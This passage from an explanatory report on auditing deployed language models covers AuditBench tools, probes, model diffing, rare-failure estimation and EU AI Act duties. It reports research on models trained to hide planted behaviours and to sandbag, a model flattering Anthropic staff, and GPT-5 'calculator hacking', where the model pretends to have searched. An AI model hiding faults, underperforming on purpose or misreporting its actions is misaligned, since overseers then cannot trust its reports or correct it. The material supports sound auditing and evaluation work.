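| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat template's markers. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. These methods can get around training that applies only to the model's normal replies. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When it wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent investigating the model learned what to test.

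None of the three tricks helped when the agent had to use them by hand, but they did when a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

The gains also depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. With generated prompts, text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in one group of models trained on documents. In the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A deployer doesn't know which group its model resembles.

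### Why better evidence may not help

Several tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some agents barely tried the tool they were given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered manual text completion, the agent never called it.

Other agents followed the tool's evidence and neglected their own questions. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with ordinary chat did, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model resisted being shut down. Petri's standard seeds tend to focus on dramatic sabotage, so these agents were often looking for the wrong behaviour. Honesty steering, which changes the model's activations to make it more candid, caused models to confess to faults they didn't have.

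Agents also misread good clues. One model became much more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger investigator might make fewer of these mistakes, but human staff could easily make them too. If the insurer buys an auditing tool, it should plant a known fault in a copy of its system, for example by adding a line to the system prompt, and see whether its own team finds the fault.

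AuditBench also differs from the insurer's problem because its models were deliberately given a behaviour and trained to hide it. A model that misfiles letters with quoted refusals isn't hiding anything, and anyone who sends it the right letter will see the mistake. For finding that kind of fault, varied inputs matter more than techniques for getting a model to confess. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise gradually from many parts of training.

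### Reading activations

With white-box access, a tester can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in the model's activations. If $a$ is the list of activations at one point in the model, the probe calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}},$$

where the tester fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. The insurer could collect 200 letters about refused claims and 200 that only quote an old refusal, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe works on new letters but the model still misfiles them, the information is present inside the model and the model isn't using it properly. A clearer prompt might then be enough to fix the problem.

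A tester who uses a probe must know what to look for, and even then the probe can fail. In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on tests than they could, and challenged another team to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten methods, including probes and prompting, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

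A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d$ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and nearly all the $f$ values are zero for any given text. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where its $f$ value is high.

In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with the autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with many generated prompts. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

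Shenoy and colleagues trained an add-on, a small set of extra weights, that makes a model describe what it has learned. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on to make all of them report their behaviours correctly. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. The researchers compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench reports 58% for text completion, so the advantage over this kind of prompting may be very small.

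The add-on did better on Taylor's sandbagging models, where the earlier methods had failed. It made them describe some form of sandbagging in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. This difference is a useful hint, but a tester couldn't conclude much from one such answer.

### Comparing two models

If the insurer fine-tunes a model on old claims, it can compare the new version with the original to find what changed. The simplest method doesn't need white-box access. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar differences and summarised each group in a sentence. The researchers then checked the summaries on 500 new prompts.

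One pair consisted of a small Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method detected that the copy gave harmful advice. This difference appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, but the copy was the worse of the two every time. The method also detected that the copy's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Kempf's team compared the method with a more complex one that passes both models' answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. The two methods did about equally well overall, but only the simpler one detected the shorter answers.

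Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. The model never stated that assumption in its answers to the test prompts, so neither method could find it in the text. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. An insurer might well care about such an assumption, since it could affect a decision without appearing in a letter.

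Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can reveal things that prompting misses. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent that made this comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. However, narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, and a developer's broad post-training may not leave traces as clear.

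Researchers can also compare the internals of unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports political findings that were partly expected, but it also reports a feature its researchers had not been looking for, which controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When they strengthened this feature, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

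That discovery took far more work than most deployers could manage. The researchers trained their comparison tool on 100 million matched pairs of activations. Most of the features it marked as unique to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers had to filter and test the features. Some features appeared in only some training runs. The method also worked poorly in early attempts to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, the comparison the insurer would want.

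### Whether open weights make a model easier to inspect

Supporters of open weights argue that anyone can examine an open-weight model, while only the developer can examine a closed one. They are right about every activation-based method above. Outsiders can't train a probe on Claude or compare its activations with an earlier version's unless Anthropic gives them access.

Open weights also help with prompting. AuditBench classes text completion, user sampling and prefilling as black-box tools, but they all require control over the exact text the model reads. Deployers have that control when they run their own copy, but not when they use a service that accepts only chat messages. Many leading models no longer allow prefilling, so Meridian Labs turned it off by default in Petri. The tools that did best in AuditBench are therefore easier to use on an open-weight model, even if the tester doesn't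 examine its activations.

The main objection is that few deployers can use this access. AuditBench had to filter the output of its sparse autoencoder in several stages before an agent could use it. A council that runs a small model on one machine is unlikely to employ anyone who can do that.

Deployers also lack baseline data. An unusual activation means little unless the tester knows what is normal. Seeing what post-training changed requires an earlier version of the model, which the developer may not have released. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on has a related limit. It made models report two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the team had added them through later fine-tuning, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the starting model already had them. The insurer would therefore learn more from it about the effects of its own fine-tuning than about what the developer had put in.

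A closed developer has both the specialists and the earlier versions of its models. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it compared the internal workings of Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of training to see how test awareness developed. A closed model may therefore have been inspected much more thoroughly than an open one, even though anybody could have examined the open one. But customers have to trust the developer's account of what it found.

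The argument for open weights is much stronger for researchers than for individual deployers. If a university examines a popular model and publishes the prompts that expose a fault, every deployer of that model can run them. The council in north Wales would benefit without having to read activations itself. But nobody else is likely to test the council's own prompt with its residents' mixture of Welsh and English, so the council should spend its limited time testing real emails, changing one thing at a time.

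## How to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests

By changing one thing at a time, the insurer may learn that a quoted refusal makes its model misfile letters, but not how many customers this will affect in a year. A small test can also miss a rarer fault. Tail risk is the probability of severe behaviour that is too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The insurer can use simple arithmetic to work out how large an ordinary test would have to be to observe such behaviour, and researchers have developed methods that estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs.

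### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability $p$, and the requests are independent, so one result doesn't affect the chances for the next. The model then handles $n$ requests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 letters has only a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 300 letters, but an insurer with 200,000 letters a year would see about 20 such failures annually.

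After a test with no failures, the tester needs to know how high $p$ could still be. The standard 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 tests without a failure, $p$ could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day on a service with 100,000 daily requests. To rule out more than 20 misfiled letters a year, the insurer would need 30,000 failure-free tests. One machine could run them in three and a half days at ten seconds each, but staff would also have to agree on the correct filing for each letter.

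The limit is too optimistic when the tests aren't independent. Running 60 letters five times each gives 300 results, but if the model always treats a given letter the same way, the insurer has really made only 60 tests, and the limit is 5%. For cases in between, a common approximation with $k$ runs per letter is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same letter. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 results are worth 100. Letters about the same storm also resemble each other, as do test letters that a language model wrote from one prompt, so they count for less than their number suggests.

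Failures can also cluster in use. If a host installs faulty serving software, thousands of letters may go wrong in one day, even if tests the week before found no failures.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests record only one or a few answers to each question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this can miss. They asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks. They took one answer to each question at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1.

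| Model | Questions with a harmful answer when asked once | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of questions that drew a harmful answer rose from five to about 232. Most of the harmful answers were rare. A person who asks once will usually get a refusal, but a service with millions of users will produce some harmful answers. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more after about 1,000 answers per question.

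A small language model judged 10,000 answers to each question. If it wrongly flagged two refusals in every 100,000, it would flag at least one answer for 18% of the questions, the same share as for Olmo. The Olmo figure could therefore be mostly judge error. Judge error would explain only a small part of Llama's 74%, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals much more often.

The insurer's test has the same problem. A letter that the model misfiles 1% of the time will pass five runs in a row 95% of the time. The insurer should run its hardest letters far more times than its routine ones.

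### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often. The tester then corrects for the alteration. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the altered version does. The tester draws $k$ answers from the altered version and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

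where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each failure thus counts for less if the altered version makes it more likely. The tester can compute both probabilities by multiplying together those of the answer's tokens.

For example, the original model might give a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 runs, and the altered version once in five. Each failure then counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If 500 runs of the altered version produce 100 failures, the estimate is

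$$\frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001,$$

which is correct. With 500 runs of the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures at all.

Angell and colleagues report that this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on harmless questions, though they tested only 20 leading questions for each. The comparison is weaker for rarer failures. Ten failures in 10,000 direct samples are consistent with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and they left out questions on which direct sampling found no failures. One of their estimated failure rates is five in a trillion, which is too low for any direct test to confirm.

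The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the altered version rarely or never produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the model in the example has a second fault, which appears once in 1,000 runs of the original but only once in 10,000 runs of the altered version. Each such failure would count as 10, but 500 runs of the altered version have only a 5% chance of including one. The tester would usually estimate a failure rate of 0.01% when the true rate is 0.11%.

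*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) found this weakness in tests on computer code. Reweighting was accurate for short expressions, which failed in a single way, but was sometimes far off for longer functions, which failed in several ways. The paper's method, ALE, can instead measure how the failure rate changes as the alteration gets weaker and extend that trend back to the original model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. For rates as low as one in 100,000, ALE needed up to about 1,000 judged answers, while direct sampling would need hundreds of thousands.

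ALE requires the model from before and after the fine-tuning that made the failure rarer, so an insurer can use it to test its own fine-tuning but may not be able to test the developer's. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the original model. It devotes more computation to unfinished answers whose internal activations suggest that a failure is likely.

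Each of these estimates applies only to the exact wording of the input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. In 100 answers per question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and 61% of their worst rewordings. An insurer that precisely measures the failure rate for one customer's letter therefore learns little about the rate when another customer words the same letter differently.

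### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst input will be when a model handles many more inputs than the tester tried. They first measure the probability of failure for each test input. They then convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and look at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest score among $n$ inputs should often follow a straight line:

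$$\psi(n) \approx a + b \ln n.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to a larger $n$.

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 letters and finds that about one in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-3}$, while the worst letter has a probability of $10^{-2}$. Testing ten times as many letters therefore shrinks the exponent of the highest probability found from −3 to −2, or by a third. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase will shrink it by a third again.

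| Number of letters | Failure probability of the worst letter |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-3}$ = 0.1% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-2}$ = 1% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-1.33}$ ≈ 4.6% |
| 100,000 | $10^{-0.89}$ ≈ 13% |

No letter in the test failed more than once in 100 runs, but within six months the insurer should expect to receive one that the model misfiles about once in eight runs. The insurer can also combine the forecast probabilities to find the chance of at least one failure across all the letters:

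$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This chance can be high even if no single letter is likely to fail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. Those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities was below two percentage points.

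If the forecast is off by a factor of ten, an insurer that expects 20 misfiled letters a year could get 200. The insurer could use such a forecast to see that a fault needs attention, but it is too rough for setting a compensation budget.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute if the tester has access to token probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Sampling whole answers includes those other wordings and needs only black-box access, but it takes much more compute. With 100 runs for each of 1,000 letters, the insurer would need almost 12 days on one machine, and 100 runs cannot reliably measure probabilities below 1%. Importance sampling can estimate these probabilities with less compute if the tester has the weights. Angell and colleagues combined the two ideas, using 30% of their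 reworded questions to predict the worst probabilities in the other 70%.

The forecast assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. If the insurer starts selling flood cover next spring, letters from this winter can't show how the model will handle the new claims. Jones and colleagues also tested volumes at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set, so forecasts for larger volumes assume that the line stays straight beyond the range anyone has checked.

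### Sequential sampling

Sequential sampling breaks one small probability into several larger ones. To reach an extreme event $F_m$, the model must first pass through milder events $F_1$, $F_2$ and so on, each of which includes the next. The probability of the extreme event is

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}),$$

where $P(F_2 \mid F_1)$ is the probability of the second event given the first. A tester can measure several probabilities of about one in ten much more easily than a single probability of one in 10,000.

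Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a tool called RareTrap on this principle. One of their tests looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste a great deal of computing time. For the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, RareTrap started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest answers, all of about 440 tokens or more. It then made small changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that took the answer below 440 tokens, until it had a new set of 1,000. The longest 100 answers in that set had at least 645 tokens. RareTrap repeated the process from there, and 33.1% of the third set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

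$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.331 = 0.33\%.$$

This took 2,800 runs. The same number of random prompts would have produced about nine such answers, so direct sampling would also have given a usable estimate. RareTrap is more useful for rarer events. It took 3,700 runs to estimate a 0.023% probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a medium reasoning setting, would exceed 6,000 tokens. Direct sampling with that many runs would be expected to produce fewer than one such answer.

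RareTrap needs only prompts and answers, so it also works on hosted and closed models. In all four cases where the researchers compared it with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% range from direct sampling. The researchers make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

The method also works only for failures that come in degrees. An answer can be 440, 645 or 20,000 tokens long, but a model either files a claim as refused or doesn't. The insurer could instead measure the probability that the model gives to the word "refused", which requires access to token probabilities. This won't help with a backdoor that has no effect until an exact phrase appears, because the model shows no milder form of the behaviour without the phrase.

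| Method | What the estimate covers | Access needed | Size of the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | One exact input | Weights | 500 to 1,000 answers per input |
| Extrapolation | A larger number of similar inputs | Token probabilities, or answers alone at much higher cost | 100 to 1,000 inputs, with at least 100 answers each if sampled |
| Sequential sampling | A defined collection of prompts | Prompts and answers | 200 to 3,700 answers in total |

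A deployer comparing such methods should check whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. An estimate ten times too high may waste some staff time, while one ten times too low could leave customers without money. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets testers penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

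### Every rate depends on the inputs

RareTrap builds its prompts by choosing tokens from a model's vocabulary, and its estimates can depend heavily on which model is used. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Both figures can be correct because they describe different collections of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are "not [...] estimates of deployment prevalence".

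The number of letters a model misfiles also depends on how often unusual letters arrive. Suppose a model misfiles 20% of letters that quote an old refusal and 0.01% of all others. If one letter in 1,000 quotes a refusal, the model will misfile about 60 of the insurer's 200,000 letters a year. If one in 50 does, it will misfile about 820. Only the insurer can find out which figure applies, by counting how many of its letters quote a refusal.

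Once it knows the proportions, the insurer can test unusual letters more heavily and correct for this afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Software gives each item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance of entering the sample. Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. The score isn't used to judge whether an item breaks the rules.

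An insurer could search its 200,000 letters for refusal wording and find it in 2,000. It then tests 500 of those letters and 500 of the rest. If the model misfiles 25 of the first group and none of the second, the estimated rate is

$$1\% \times 5\% + 99\% \times 0\% = 0.05\%,$$

or about 100 letters a year. A random sample of 1,000 would have included only about ten letters with refusal wording, and probably no failures.

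This gives a good estimate for the fault the insurer knew about, but not for the others. Finding no failures in 500 ordinary letters is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or almost 1,200 letters a year. The insurer should therefore put most of any extra testing into the ordinary letters, even though they look safer.

### Replaying real conversations

A deployer that has kept its past inputs can replay them through a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model counts the known kinds. After release, the team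 repeats the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble.

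For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. A deployer replacing a model with a similar version may therefore learn almost as much from its existing failure records, if it has them, as from a simulation.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is another reason for the insurer to test on its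 production serving software.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. A model asked to identify tests flagged at least 98.9% of examples from traditional evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The forecasts and the rates after release came from the same judge model, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge was right. If it missed half of the deceptive replies, both rates would be half of what they should be and could still agree.

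Like any direct sampling, replay measures rare events poorly. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. Their audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. This limit is higher than the roughly one in 233,000 that the $3/n$ rule would give, because the team assumed that its audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten cases and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

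Past inputs can also go out of date. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under the same OpenAI model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. An insurer that replays letters from a quiet June could get a poor forecast for a stormy January.

The council in north Wales has years of emails to replay but no past conversations for its new housing assistant. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of them predicted OpenAI's real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds most closely linked to tool use and long tasks.

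WildChat would suit the council badly because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, while some housing applicants will send forty messages in Welsh. The council would do better to run a small trial with staff watching and use those conversations to test later versions.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

People can't read 100,000 answers, so large tests depend on a judge model. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The share of answers it flags is

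$$\theta_{\text{flagged}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the insurer's model writes 100,000 letters to customers, and 100 of them contain an invented policy rule. A judge that catches 90% of the bad letters and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones will flag 90 bad letters and about 100 good ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate of 0.1%. If only ten letters contained an invented rule, the judge would flag nine of them and still flag about 100 good ones.

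Catching more of the bad letters would not reduce these false alarms. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of real violations the judge catches above a set level.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

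$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{flagged}} - f}{r - f}.$$

In the example, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the true rate. The tester estimates $r$ and $f$ from answers that people have labelled.

When failures are rare, a small error in $f$ can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If staff check the judge on 1,000 good letters and it wrongly flags one, $f$ could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. If they used 0.3%, the corrected failure rate would be −0.12%, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates on a set of film recommendations was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes much less reliable as the judge gets worse, and can produce a figure further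 from the truth than the raw one.

False alarms distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. In the earlier example, each real failure counted as 0.0005, but an ordinary correct answer counts as about 1.25, because the original model gives it more often than the altered version does. If the judge wrongly flags one correct answer out of 500, that error adds 1.25 / 500, or 0.25 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. A person should therefore check every flagged answer with a large weight.

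When failures are rare, people can often read everything the judge flags. Staff could read the insurer's 190 flagged letters in a day or two and remove the false alarms without any formula. Missed failures are much harder to find. The ten bad letters the judge missed are among 99,810 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. The insurer can estimate $r$ by writing 200 letters with invented rules and counting how many the judge flags, though real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones.

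A clean result is very weak evidence when the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge in a live customer-transaction system caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of individual failures and flags nothing in $n$ tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/(0.2n)$. After 300 tests without a flag, the true rate could still be 5%, or 5,000 failures a day on a service with 100,000 daily requests.

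## The documentation a deployer needs and who can supply it

An insurer that has measured how often its model misfiles letters should record the model files, settings and letters it used in the test. Without that record, nobody will know whether the error rate still holds after the next software update. The insurer also needs facts that its own tests can't supply, such as what the developer removed from the training data. EU law requires developers to share some of those facts but exempts many open-weight releases from part of that duty.

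### What EU law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that many operations, so most language models that can read a claims letter qualify.

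Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to the organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the organisation is based outside the EU or releases the model through a site such as Hugging Face. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities and provide information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

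The AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that companies building on a model must receive. It includes the model's intended tasks, its licence and use policy, the software versions it needs, the largest input it accepts, and instructions for integrating it. The developer must also describe the type and origin of its data and how it selected that data.

The developer gives test results to the authorities, so they are not on the list. But Article 53 requires enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer that knew its model misread quoted refusals would arguably have to mention this, though it may still protect trade secrets.

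Suppose the home insurer also sells policies in Ireland, and so uses its model inside the EU. If it builds its own claims system around the model, it can ask the developer for the Annex XII information. If it buys a finished claims product instead, the developer supplies that information to the product's vendor, and the insurer has to ask the vendor for it.

Anyone can read the public training summary. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers give the size of their data in broad bands, the date of the newest data, and a description of their main sources. They also list the top tenth of the websites they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken, and name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data. The insurer could learn from this that its model was trained on another company's outputs, but not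 whether the data included claims letters.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or supply the Annex XII information, but they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. In the Act, "open-source" refers to the licence, so an open-weight model can qualify even if its training data is secret.

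The law's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. Open releases help research, innovation and economic growth, and a model counts as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public.

The second reason is weak, because a deployer can't read a model's training history from its weights. The European Commission partly concedes this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so the summary and the copyright policy remain compulsory. The same argument applies to how a developer selected and filtered its data. Annex XII covers this information, but an exempt developer can leave it out.

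In principle, a deployer still gets some documentation. To qualify, a developer must publish information on using the model, which the guidelines say should cover its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. But Chae and colleagues note that a developer can often meet this condition by publishing a model card, and many cards contain little detail.

A small research group may have no one to handle EU paperwork, and it can't know who has downloaded its model. The exemption also spares it from appointing a representative in the EU. These are good reasons for that, but weaker reasons to waive the Annex XII documentation, since the group could write it once and upload it with the weights.

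To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if the licence permits only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The developer also loses it if users must buy support or can get the model only through the developer's own paid service. Optional paid services are acceptable, as are narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate to a serious risk. A deployer should therefore read the licence before asking for documents, because it may have a right to the Annex XII information for a model with a restrictive licence that it would not have for a more freely licensed one.

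No licence exempts a model with systemic risk, meaning one that could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes this risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, although a developer can argue against the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. A common estimate is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

Training Marin Snowball, with 67 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, takes about $4 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations before post-training, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, but even if Kimi used only one in twenty, its training would cross the threshold after about 12 trillion tokens. The exemption therefore matters most for small and medium-sized models, which are also the ones most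 deployers download.

### When changing a model brings a developer's duties

A company that modifies a model becomes the legal developer of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's general abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

The insurer is nowhere near that limit. Suppose it fine-tunes a model on 40,000 old letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 120 million tokens. If the developer trained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the insurer's share is

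$$\frac{120 \text{ million}}{15 \text{ trillion}} = 0.0008\%.$$

If the deployer can't find out or estimate how much computing power the developer used, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of $10^{23}$ operations for a model without systemic risk. The insurer's fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, several thousand times less. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes and the data it added.

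This eases the burden on deployers that modify models, but those that download a modified model may not get the documentation they need. A volunteer who quantizes a popular model does no training, and so has no obligation to tell anyone what changed. Much of what is on Hugging Face consists of such copies.

A deployer can also take on a developer's duties without modifying the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU when it releases a model, and the insurer puts a system built on that model into service in Ireland, then under the guidelines, the insurer counts as the model's provider. It would then have to provide documentation about the model's training, which it knows nothing about.

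The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Enforcement, amendments and US rules

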